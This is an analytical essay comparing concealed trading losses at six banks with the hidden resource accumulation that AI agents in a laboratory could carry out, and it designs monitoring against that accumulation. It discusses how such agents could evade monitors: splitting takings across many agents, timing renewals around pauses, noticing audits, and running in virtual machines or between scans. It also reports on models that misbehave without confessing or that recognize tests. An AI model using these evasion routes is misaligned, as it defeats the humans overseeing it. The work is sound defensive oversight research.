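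Merrill had made a similar mistake before. The SEC (2023) charged it and its parent holding company with using, for about a decade, a $25,000 threshold for reporting suspicious transactions when the rules required $5,000. In the later case, the bank had chosen its own threshold and tested it properly, but failed to act on the results. A laboratory that samples the agent activity its monitor scores as harmless should decide beforehand what result would make it lower the threshold.

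### Why most alerts are false

Organizations set high thresholds because reviewers have limited time and most alerts turn out to be harmless. Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare.

Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 10 of those runs divert resources. A monitor catches 90 percent of the diversions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest runs. It then produces 9 real alerts and about 500 false ones (0.5 percent of 99,990). Only 9 of 509 alerts, or 1.8 percent, are real. In general, if p is the share of runs that divert resources, d the share of diversions that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then:

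P(diversion, given an alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 0.01 percent of monitored cases involve hidden accumulation, and the system flags 90 percent of those and 0.5 percent of the rest, then 100,000 cases produce about 509 alerts, of which 9 are real. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would add only one real alert. For half of the alerts to be real at 90 percent detection, the false alert rate would have to fall from 0.5 percent to about 0.009 percent.

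If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, 509 alerts take 85 hours, or a working day for eleven people. Suppose the laboratory raised the monitor's alert threshold, and this cut false flags to 0.05 percent but also cut the catch rate to 60 percent. Reviewers would then receive 56 alerts, 6 of them real. They would spend far less time on false alerts, but four diversions a day would go unnoticed instead of one.

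A second monitor that rereads the flagged runs can help more. If it keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and discards 95 percent of the false ones, reviewers receive about 8 real alerts and 25 false ones. These figures hold only if the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful when they share a model.

### Grouping alerts

Reviewers can also examine groups of alerts instead of single ones. Suppose the 100,000 runs come from 1,000 agents that each complete 100 a day, and one agent makes all 10 diversions. An honest agent triggers a false alert once every two days on average, while the diverting agent triggers about nine alerts a day.

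If reviewers look only at agents with five or more alerts in a day, they are almost certain to see the diverting agent. An honest agent has about a 1 in 6,300 chance of reaching five in a day, so one of the 999 honest agents does so roughly once every six days. Reviewers therefore examine one or two cases each day instead of 509 alerts.

This result depends on false alerts being scattered at random, which they often aren't. An agent with an unusual but legitimate job, such as testing the laboratory's security, might trigger dozens every day. Its reviewers would be tempted to exclude it permanently, as Macquarie excluded whole types of trade. It would be safer to give the agent its own baseline and investigate when its alert count rises well above that level.

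Grouping by agent fails completely if ten different agents each divert one run. Each would typically have a single alert, and so would about 300 honest agents. The laboratory then has to group the same alerts in another way:

| Grouping | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent that diverts resources repeatedly | The agent passes the work to new agents |
| Task | Several agents on one assignment taking more than it needs | The same behaviour spreads across unrelated tasks |
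| Destination | Many agents sending data or money to one outside address | The address changes, or nothing leaves the laboratory |

Grouping alerts by destination would suit a case like ROME's, where mining needed outside connections. But a public code library that every agent visits will collect many false alerts, so the reviewer should compare the number of alerts for a destination with its share of ordinary traffic. One alert among 100,000 visits to a code library means little, but nine among twelve visits to an address that nobody has used before deserve attention.

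### Many small takings

Limits on individual agents have the same weakness. Suppose a laboratory investigates any agent that uses more than 100 GPU-hours a day beyond what its task should need. If 200 agents each take 90 extra, none triggers an alert, but together they take 18,000 GPU-hours a day, equivalent to 750 GPUs running all day.

A cap on the total for related agents closes much of this gap. Agents are related if one started the other, if they work on the same task, or if they act for the same engineer. If the cap were 2,000 unexplained GPU-hours for a task and every agent it leads to, the GPU-hours taken in this example would reach it at the 23rd agent. Spending needs its own cap, with totals by recipient as well as by task. Forty agents with a $500 daily limit could each pay $450 to the same cloud account, and only the recipient's total of $18,000 would look unusual.

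Summing also makes small amounts easier to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose an agent's daily use typically differs from the estimate by s GPU-hours, its standard deviation, and that n agents each take x extra. The total excess is nx. If the ordinary differences are independent, their total has a standard deviation of only s√n, because some are positive and some negative. The excess, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

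nx / (s√n) = x√n / s

If s is 50 GPU-hours and each agent takes an extra 10 a day, one agent's excess on one day is 0.2 standard deviations, too small to notice. The combined excess of 200 agents is 2.8 standard deviations after one day and 8.9 after ten. But this method works only if the estimates are right on average. If engineers underestimate every task by 10 GPU-hours, honest agents will show the same excess, so someone has to keep correcting the estimates.

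Limits should apply to gross totals. Suppose agents can lend one another unused chips, and one agent borrows 500 while lending out 480. It has arranged loans totaling 980 chips, but a limit on net borrowing would count only 20. Similarly, a cap should count all the chips an agent obtains during a day, as well as the number it holds at any moment.

Concentration measures detect the opposite pattern, in which one agent accounts for far more than its share. The simplest is a share of the total, the figure missing from Macquarie's weekly summary. If 50 agents on a project extend the expiry dates of temporary machines 400 times in a month, an equal share would be 8 each. An agent with 280 extensions may have a good reason, but someone should ask for it. A concentration measure would miss the 200 agents that each took 90 GPU-hours, because their shares are equal, and a cap on the group's total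 would miss the agent with 280 extensions if the project's total looked normal, so a laboratory needs both checks. It can run both from the same log if the log records which agent made each request and which agent or person started that agent.

### How laboratories monitor their own agents

AI laboratories have described a different kind of monitoring, in which a second AI model checks what agents did. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from GovAI, an organization that studies AI governance, explains that the monitor reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers to examine. The monitoring is offline, meaning that it happens after the agents have acted, so it can't prevent an action. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about this practice.

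According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's risk report, roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent software passed through one of its monitors at some point. A second stage removed false positives and left about 50 transcripts a week for Anthropic's researchers to read. The company acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to turn it off, describing those only in an unpublished version of the report.

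Fifty transcripts a week is a small number compared with the more than 3,500 weekly alerts that the monitor in the example above would produce. To pass on only 50, a second stage would have to discard almost 99 percent of them. Anthropic's monitors may have a much lower error rate, or its agents may complete fewer runs. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the second stage discards only false alarms or also discards some real ones, as the score threshold at Merrill did.

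The companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that researchers write to include the kind of harm a misbehaving agent might do. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only the obvious cases. If employees had flagged 10 of 100 bad transcripts, a monitor that caught only those 10 would still match this result. Some models also recognize tests or evade monitors, so a good result on synthetic attacks may not carry over to real ones.

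GovAI recommends that companies report the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The first three figures matter together, because the chance of catching a bad run is their product. With illustrative values of 50 percent for coverage, 72 percent for attacks that reach a reviewer and 90 percent for those that the reviewer escalates:

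0.50 × 0.72 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32

In this example, the laboratory would catch about a third of bad runs, even though each reviewer and each monitor seemed to perform well. Extending coverage to every agent would double that share, which no improvement to the monitor could do.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, though it gives no figure for "most". It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It paused work on its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier for them, adapted so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

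Gaps in coverage can last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on one stream of exchanges with contractors for eleven months. Those filters check conversations, not agents' use of resources, but the failure resembles the exclusion of Klein's trades from the weekly summary. A filter's error rate does not account for traffic that never reaches it. A laboratory could detect this kind of gap by comparing the number of items that enter each stream every day with the number its monitor processes. In this case, the two counts would have differed by an average of about 400,000 a day.

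Reading transcripts also detects some kinds of accumulation better than others. A monitor should have a good chance of recognizing an agent that searches for passwords, because the search itself looks suspicious. But if 200 agents each ask for slightly more computing power than they need, every transcript looks ordinary, and only the total is suspicious. A laboratory that monitors transcripts therefore also needs caps on total use across agents.

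### Agents that nobody approved

This monitoring assumes that the organization knows which agents it has. But employees install agents without asking, and agents can set up further programs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how a company might find unapproved agents on its Windows computers.

They first model how the number of unapproved tools could grow. Let X be the number of scripts, automations and similar items that employees' agents have created without approval. Each month the organization retires a share δ of them. A share φ can act as agents themselves, and each of those creates σ new items a month. A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of them adds ρ items. Then:

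Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

If σφ is greater than δ, the number grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents. Suppose σφ is 0.10. If the company retires 5 percent of the stock a month, the existing stock grows by 5 percent a month before anyone adds to it. If it retires 15 percent and each employee's agent adds half an item a month, the stock levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. Canale and Soulis chose such values for illustration and know of no measurement of σ, so their model identifies a threshold but can't forecast growth. As with hidden positions in banks, the outcome depends on whether removal keeps pace with growth, and a company has to find items before it can deliberately remove them.

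Searching for behaviour typical of agents is a poor way to find them. An agent usually keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands, but so does ordinary software. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically and differ only in whether the service on the other end is an AI model. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both twins or neither.

Researchers tested detection methods on 12 simulated agents and 9 harmless workloads, including three twins. Each of two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation, and missed two or three of the agents. The researchers' program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a process communicates with. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and detected each of the 12 agents in most of its five test runs, though it detected two of them in only three.

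| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule for scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Canale and Soulis caution that the test is too small to rank the methods, and that they corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. Although there were no false alarms in nine harmless workloads, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about a third. In the earlier example, a rate of only 0.5 percent produced 500 false alerts alongside 9 real ones, so a company would need to test thousands of harmless workloads to estimate the burden on its reviewers.

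Timing caused most of the program's misses. It is designed to scan once an hour, and it identifies many AI services from Windows' temporary list of recently visited domain names. Entries disappeared from that list within five minutes, even while the agent's connection stayed open. When an agent connected only now and then, 15 of 40 scans at random moments detected it. If the agent kept working this way all day and each hourly scan had the same chance of detecting it, four scans would find it about 85 percent of the time. The program completely missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one that ran in a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. The program was designed for employees who are not trying to hide anything, so these results are little evidence of how well it would detect an agent that is trying to hide.

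In an AI laboratory, knowing which service an agent uses is less useful, because approved and unapproved agents may all use the laboratory's own models. But the laboratory runs those models and can log every request. If each approved agent has its own identity, a request from any other account is a reason to look for an unapproved agent, however briefly it ran and whatever computer it ran on. An agent that ran its own copy of a model on diverted chips would not appear in the log, so the laboratory would have to look for chips that are in use but have no assigned job.

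## What exposed the traders, and what could expose an agent

All six banks eventually found the hidden position, several of them through an anomaly much like others that staff had already let pass. Some traders were exposed when they fled the country after the money ran out or confessed in a meeting. These events may have no equivalent for an AI agent, which does not flee and cannot be counted on to confess.

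### Barings: seven weeks of questions

Leeson's position came to light when Barings could no longer pay for it. By then the Singapore exchange had been asking about account 88888 for seven weeks. Its first query, on January 5, 1995, concerned a $100 million gap in the margin payments. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster*, reported that the exchange's letter of January 11 raised a second problem, that Barings itself seemed to have financed the positions in the account, although the exchange prohibited members from financing their customers' trading. Barings would have discovered that the customer did not exist if anyone there had tried to identify them.

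That same month the auditors spent two weeks trying to get a satisfactory explanation from Leeson for the yen missing from the Singapore office's balance sheet, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. On February 8 the bank's risk committee heard that Barings had paid the money to the French bank BNP by mistake, a story the bank could have checked by calling BNP.

The treasurer, Tony Hawes, travelled to Singapore on February 6 because the unreconciled funding worried him. The Independent reported that around the same time the head of the Singapore office accepted that someone other than Leeson should run settlements, but by then it was too late to matter. Leeson left Singapore on February 23, the day Barings failed to meet its margin requirements, and managers found the account within hours.

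Measuring the loss took longer than finding the account. Officials still had no precise figure on Saturday, February 25. That afternoon, investigators in Singapore reported open options worth at least £200 million, bringing the total to at least £585 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *The final bid to save Barings*. The eventual figure was far higher.

The January warnings involved much smaller sums than the true losses, which may be one reason managers treated them as clerical problems. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* suggested that managers might still have stopped the collapse if they had paid proper attention. Singapore's inspectors thought the exchange could also have recognized irregularities in Barings' business, according to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*.

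### Société Générale: a cancelled trade in a saved file

The eight fictitious forwards that hid Kerviel's 2007 profits led to the discovery of his fraud. At the end of December, the other party recorded for them was the subsidiary ClickOptions. The daily report on counterparty risk, the danger that the other side of a trade fails to pay, left out trades within the group, so the forwards did not appear in it. On January 2, 2008, Kerviel asked a colleague to replace ClickOptions with an outside broker, and the change took effect the next day.

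The broker was small and had no collateral agreement with the bank. Société Générale's inspectors noted that such firms were useful to Kerviel because the bank exchanged no margin with them. This let the trades avoid the margin check, but a bank has to hold more capital against unsecured debt, so the lack of collateral also made them conspicuous in the bank's capital calculations.

On January 7 the daily report showed an exposure to the broker of about EUR 2.3 billion, so large that staff suspected an error. Kerviel gave an explanation that his colleague did not understand, then cancelled the trades on January 9. The risk staff closed the matter the next morning. But on January 8 the back office had sent a copy of its data to the accounting division, which used it to calculate how much capital the bank needed at the end of the year. That copy still contained the trades after Kerviel cancelled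 them in the live system.

The calculation was ready on January 15. The eight trades had added about EUR 3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total from which it works out its required capital. An accountant asked about them and learned that Kerviel had cancelled them. In earlier cases a cancellation had usually ended the inquiry, but this time the accounting staff needed a correct year-end figure, so they wanted to know what had replaced the trades. Over the next three days the inquiry went as follows:

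- On January 15 Kerviel said that another accounting team had approved his treatment of the trades. That team could find no record of it.
- On January 16 a control team vouched for the trades, relying on documents that Kerviel had forged.
- On January 17, in a meeting, he learned that the missing collateral agreement was causing the problem. He then said that the real counterparty was a large bank, which would have cut the figure to about EUR 390 million. The accountants asked for a signed contract.
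- On January 18 they telephoned a manager in the trading division, who was surprised by the size of the trades and by the use of a broker. Kerviel sent him a forged e-mail from the large bank.

That evening a more senior manager proposed calling the large bank on Saturday. The call showed that the trades were fictitious, and on Sunday Société Générale found the EUR 49 billion position. If the risk staff had called the broker on January 8, they could have exposed the trades eleven days earlier, while Kerviel was still building the position.

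Outsiders had also noticed his genuine trades. In November 2007 the German exchange Eurex sent Société Générale two letters about his activity. In one question, Eurex mentioned purchases of 6,000 DAX futures in two hours, worth almost EUR 1.2 billion. The compliance department asked Kerviel for an explanation and checked his answer only by sending it to his manager, who did not react. The answer did not fully address Eurex's questions. It also contradicted Eurex about whether he had been buying or selling, though Eurex was wrong on that point. In December the bank offered a conference call, but Eurex did not accept.

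Société Générale's own broker, Fimat, began an internal investigation in November 2007 because one of its desks' earnings from Kerviel's orders had risen so much. The investigators suggested asking the bank about the volume of his orders. Fimat's managers considered this premature, and the investigation was still unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

### Macquarie, Allfirst, UBS and Daiwa

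At Macquarie, a mistake by Klein triggered a routine check. On February 23, 2022, he entered a fictitious trade, closed it and reopened it later the same day. A standard risk report then showed that the trade had breached a limit. Staff escalated it that day, and at a meeting the next day Klein admitted what he had done, according to the FCA. A supervisor had asked him about another reopened trade on May 3, 2021, about halfway through the fraud.

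Allfirst's discovery began around the turn of 2002, when a back-office supervisor noticed that some of Rusnak's option trades had no confirmations. A colleague said the trades came in pairs that cancelled out, but the supervisor saw that the two options in a pair expired on different dates and asked for confirmations of all the trades. The documents Rusnak produced looked fake. Staff then wanted to phone the supposed counterparties, and on Monday, February 4, Rusnak did not come to work.

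Adoboli confessed under similar pressure. In August and September 2011, staff who checked his desk's accounts at UBS kept asking about trades that had not settled. On September 14 he left the office and emailed one of them to admit that he had invented trades.

Only Iguchi confessed when no check was about to expose him. In July 1995 he wrote to the president of Daiwa in Japan, describing the losses he had hidden. Regulators did not learn of his confession until September, when the bank chose to tell the Federal Reserve.

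| Case | What exposed the trader | Earlier signal | How long before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Demands for cash that the bank could not meet | The exchange's questions about account 88888 | 7 weeks |
| Daiwa | Confession | Bonds missing from custody | About 11 years |
| Allfirst | Routine check of confirmations | Other option pairs that nobody had confirmed | Probably years |
| Société Générale | Capital calculation, then a call to an outside bank | Seven fictitious share trades that the back office rejected | 19 months |
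| UBS | Questions about unsettled trades, then confession | Open breaches of the desk's limits | 2 to 3 months |
| Macquarie | Limit report after the trader's own mistake, then confession | Another closed trade that he reopened | Almost 10 months |

Four of the six discoveries began with routine checks. These checks succeeded where dozens of similar ones had failed, largely because someone did not accept the first explanation and asked for evidence that the trader could not easily supply.

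### What 2,402 other frauds add

Six famous cases are a narrow sample. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds people commit against the organizations they work for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, or 8 months in banking and financial services.

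Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audits 15 percent and reviews by managers 13 percent. Automated monitoring exposed 3 percent and confessions 1 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. But tips do not seem to have exposed any of the six traders. A supplier who pays a bribe or a customer who receives a false bill knows something about the fraud, while a fictitious trade involves no outsider.

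Speed varied with the method. Frauds that came to light through surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months and those found by automated monitoring 7 months, compared with 12 months for tips and 24 for frauds that the police brought to the organization's attention. The survey also compared organizations that had a control with those that did not:

| Control | Organizations that had it | Median loss with it, and without | Median duration with it, and without |
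|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000, $149,000 | 8 months, 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000, $150,000 | 9 months, 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000, $128,000 | 8 months, 12 months |

These differences do not prove that the controls work. Organizations that hold surprise audits tend to have other controls too, so the lower losses could come from any of these controls or from better management generally. In the survey, 52 percent of organizations with at least 100 employees held surprise audits, compared with 16 percent of smaller ones, and the larger organizations were also more likely to have every other control on the list.

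The survey also leaves out undetected frauds. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only completed investigations with an identified culprit counted. Leaving out undetected frauds can make a good control look ineffective. Suppose a company finds 10 frauds, each a year old, and misses 12 that have run for five years. If surprise audits then expose those 12, the median duration of its known frauds rises from one year to five.

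Such figures are easy to misinterpret. For example, the ACFE report says that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71 percent of employee tipsters had training and 29 percent did not. But 67 percent of the organizations trained their employees, so about that share of tips would have come from trained employees even if the training had no effect.

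Two or more people colluded in 49 percent of the frauds. The median loss was $55,000 for a single culprit and $324,000 for three or more, but the median duration was 12 months in both cases, so groups in this sample stole faster than individuals. Similarly, several agents working together could build up a large holding before even a reasonably quick check finds it.

### Why compulsory leave works

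Many forms of concealment need regular attention. Kerviel had to cancel each fictitious trade before the bank confirmed it, and Klein had to keep moving his clearing dates. If the trader is away, the entries fall due and the questions go to a substitute who has no reason to hide anything.

In December 1996, after the Daiwa case, the Federal Reserve issued guidance based on this idea. It advised banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Another employee should do their work, and the absence should be long enough for pending transactions to clear. The Fed also advised banks to block remote access during the absence and to stop colleagues from carrying out the absent person's instructions. Allfirst did not enforce such absences. Rusnak could use trading software outside the office, and he kept trading while he was supposed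 to be on leave.

A short calculation shows when leave exposes a hidden entry. Suppose the entry needs renewing every u days and the employee is away for L days. If the absence begins at a random point between renewals, the chance that the renewal falls due during it is:

P = L/u if L is less than u, and 1 otherwise

If a fictitious trade has a start date 30 days ahead and the bank confirms it five days before that date, the trader must renew the entry within 25 days to keep it hidden. Two weeks' leave at a random time would have a 14/25, or 56 percent, chance of catching it. But a trader who knows when the leave begins can renew the entry the evening before, which reduces the chance to zero. Klein's later trades had clearing dates one or more days ahead, so an unexpected absence could have exposed them quickly, unless he had already set dates beyond his return.

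Questions are harder to prepare for. Kerviel had to answer queries about the eight forwards on at least six of the nine working days from January 8 to 18, 2008. A stand-in could not have produced a new story each time. Similarly, when Leeson was absent in January 1995, nobody else could explain account 88888 to the exchange.

Kerviel avoided long absences. In appraisals and conversations in 2006 and 2007, his manager's superior raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays four times, and accepted his explanation that his father had died. Many honest employees also skip holidays, so reluctance alone is weak evidence. If leave is compulsory, nobody has to judge an employee's reason for not taking it.

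### Pausing an agent and handing over its work

A laboratory can pause an agent far more easily than a bank can send a trader on holiday, because it can do so on any day without warning and the agent loses no pay or promotion. The pause has to cover everything the agent can still act through, as the Federal Reserve's guidance required for people. For example, it has to cover any script the agent has written, or second agent it has started, to extend a rented machine's expiry date each night.

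Suppose a laboratory pauses an agent that repairs training runs. It first saves a copy of the records of jobs, machines and credentials, then suspends the agent's access. It gives the task to an agent built on a different model, because another copy of the same model might overlook the same things. The replacement receives the engineer's original assignment and the official records, and it answers any questions that come in. It should not start from the first agent's notes, which could pass on a false explanation.

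After 24 hours, a person checks which resources expired because nobody renewed them. If six temporary machines expired and the assignment needed only two, the other four require an explanation. The person also looks for anything still running that should have stopped, such as a job using chips although every account connected with the task is suspended. The system has to record each expiry, because otherwise a machine could shut down without anyone learning that it had existed.

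Frequent pauses reduce working time. If a laboratory with 1,000 agents gave each agent a one-in-seven chance every day of being paused for that day, about 143 would be idle or in a handover at any time. An agent would wait a week on average for its next pause, which is short enough to keep a holding small if it doubles every month, but far too long if it doubles every day.

Many agents run for only a few hours, so their work is already interrupted often. To maintain a hidden holding between sessions, such an agent would have to leave instructions somewhere, perhaps in a notes file that the next session reads or in a scheduled program. Reviewers could check those places first.

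A pause reveals nothing about a holding that needs no upkeep:

| Holding | What happens during the pause | What could find it instead |
|---|---|---|
| A machine on a prepaid outside account | It keeps running | The provider's list of accounts |
| A copied password | Nothing | A sign-in from an unexpected place |
| A copied model file | Nothing | A search of storage, or records of the copying |
| Money at an address the agent created | Nothing | A search for the payment or computing power that supplied it |

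During the pause, a laboratory can also replace every credential that the agent could have read, so that any copied passwords stop working even if nobody knows where the copies are. If someone later tries to sign in with a replaced password, the failed attempt shows that a copy exists. This would not help with credentials that belong to outsiders, such as the tokens that Mythos 5 found on a local government's website.

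### Audits at unpredictable times

Leeson removed the balance from account 88888 at month-ends, and Kerviel cancelled his false provisions before the monthly check. Both relied on knowing when somebody would look. The inspectors' list of Kerviel's nine provisions makes it possible to estimate what an unannounced check would have achieved. Between July 23, 2007, when he entered the first, and January 18, 2008, when he cancelled the last, at least one of them was in the system on 35 of 179 nights. A check on one random night would have had about a 20 percent chance of coinciding with a false provision. Five random nights would have raised that to about 66 percent:

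1 − (1 − 35/179)⁵ ≈ 0.66

The auditor would still have had to recognize the entry as false. That should have been fairly easy, because all nine entries were far larger than an ordinary provision.

In a laboratory, auditors might choose 20 agents at random without warning, list everything each one holds at that moment, and compare the list with the agent's assignment. The agents must not be able to learn of the audit in advance from a shared calendar, a new auditor's account or a sudden rise in requests for logs. Auditors can prevent that rise by copying all the logs every hour, whether or not they intend to read them. If an agent then noticed the audit and deleted its own entries, the earlier copies would be unaffected, just as the accountants still had their data after Kerviel's cancellation.

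A random audit is better than a pause at finding holdings that need no upkeep, provided the auditor searches where they are kept. It would not find a file on an outside server that appears in none of the laboratory's records.

### Bills and complaints from outside

Outside companies can often notice an agent's real activity because the agent cannot alter their records. A cloud provider bills for machines and may warn a customer whose machines are attacking others. In the ROME case, a cloud company's firewall gave the first alert. But as the bank cases show, an organization can receive a good warning from outside and still not discover the problem.

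Eurex sent its questions about Kerviel to the compliance department, which based its replies on what Kerviel told it. A laboratory would repeat that mistake if its security team forwarded a complaint about an agent to that agent and sent back its answer. Someone not involved in the task should answer from the logs. If an agent opened the outside account itself, the provider may send its warnings to an e-mail address that only the agent reads. The laboratory could give its main providers one address that agents cannot access and ask them to send complaints there about any account linked to the laboratory's name, networks or payment cards.

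Bills can also contain evidence that nobody is looking for. Kerviel's main operating centre paid EUR 6.2 million in brokerage commissions for 2007, equal to 28 percent of its earnings before those costs. In December Kerviel asked the middle office why one commission figure was so high. The amount surprised staff, but their job was only to check that it matched the invoices, and it did. Someone reviewing a cloud bill should also ask whether the task could have needed that many machines, even when every charge is genuine.

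### Reports by staff and by other agents

Tips expose more frauds than any other method in the ACFE survey, so a laboratory has good reason to make reporting easy. An engineer may notice that jobs are waiting longer than usual or that an unfamiliar machine has appeared in a project. The report should go to someone outside the team that runs the agent, because that team may lose time or miss a deadline if the agent has to stop. Daiwa, an extreme example of a recipient with something to lose, stayed silent for two months after Iguchi's letter.

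People see only a small part of what agents do, though. Other agents may see much more, since they share code, files and machines. Researchers have begun to test whether agents would report misconduct, including their own.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI asked a model to write a separate confession after each answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and did not let it affect the answer's score, so the model lost nothing by admitting a fault. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

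That figure covers all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20 percent of all cases, for example, it failed to confess to 22 percent of its misbehaviour. A model also cannot confess to a fault it doesn't recognize, so an agent that rented too many machines because it misjudged the task would not know to report it.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks in which the files contained evidence of staged misconduct by others. They counted how often the agents told outsiders, such as regulators, without being asked to. The rates differed widely between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complex or came with a detailed workflow and more tools. Most laboratory work is complex and involves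 many tools, so these results suggest that agents there would report relatively rarely unless asked to. However, the misconduct in the study was by people at invented companies, and a laboratory would want reports to reach its own security staff first.

In Vaid's experiments, where other agents committed the misconduct, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a cheat that had been accepted. These reports were about the task, so they do not show that the model would have reported the teammate.

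A laboratory could ask an agent, at the end of each task, to list every machine, credential, file and payment that it had created or knew about, including those of other agents. Reviewers could compare the list with independent records and investigate any omission, whether the agent had forgotten something or concealed it. In the bank cases, two of the three confessions came only after somebody had asked specific questions.

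Additional witnesses help only if they behave differently from one another. If 20 agents can see an unauthorized machine and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If all 20 run the same model and tend to stay silent in the same situations, the chance could be as low as 10 percent. A laboratory can measure this by having a test agent start an unauthorized machine in view of the others and counting how many report it.
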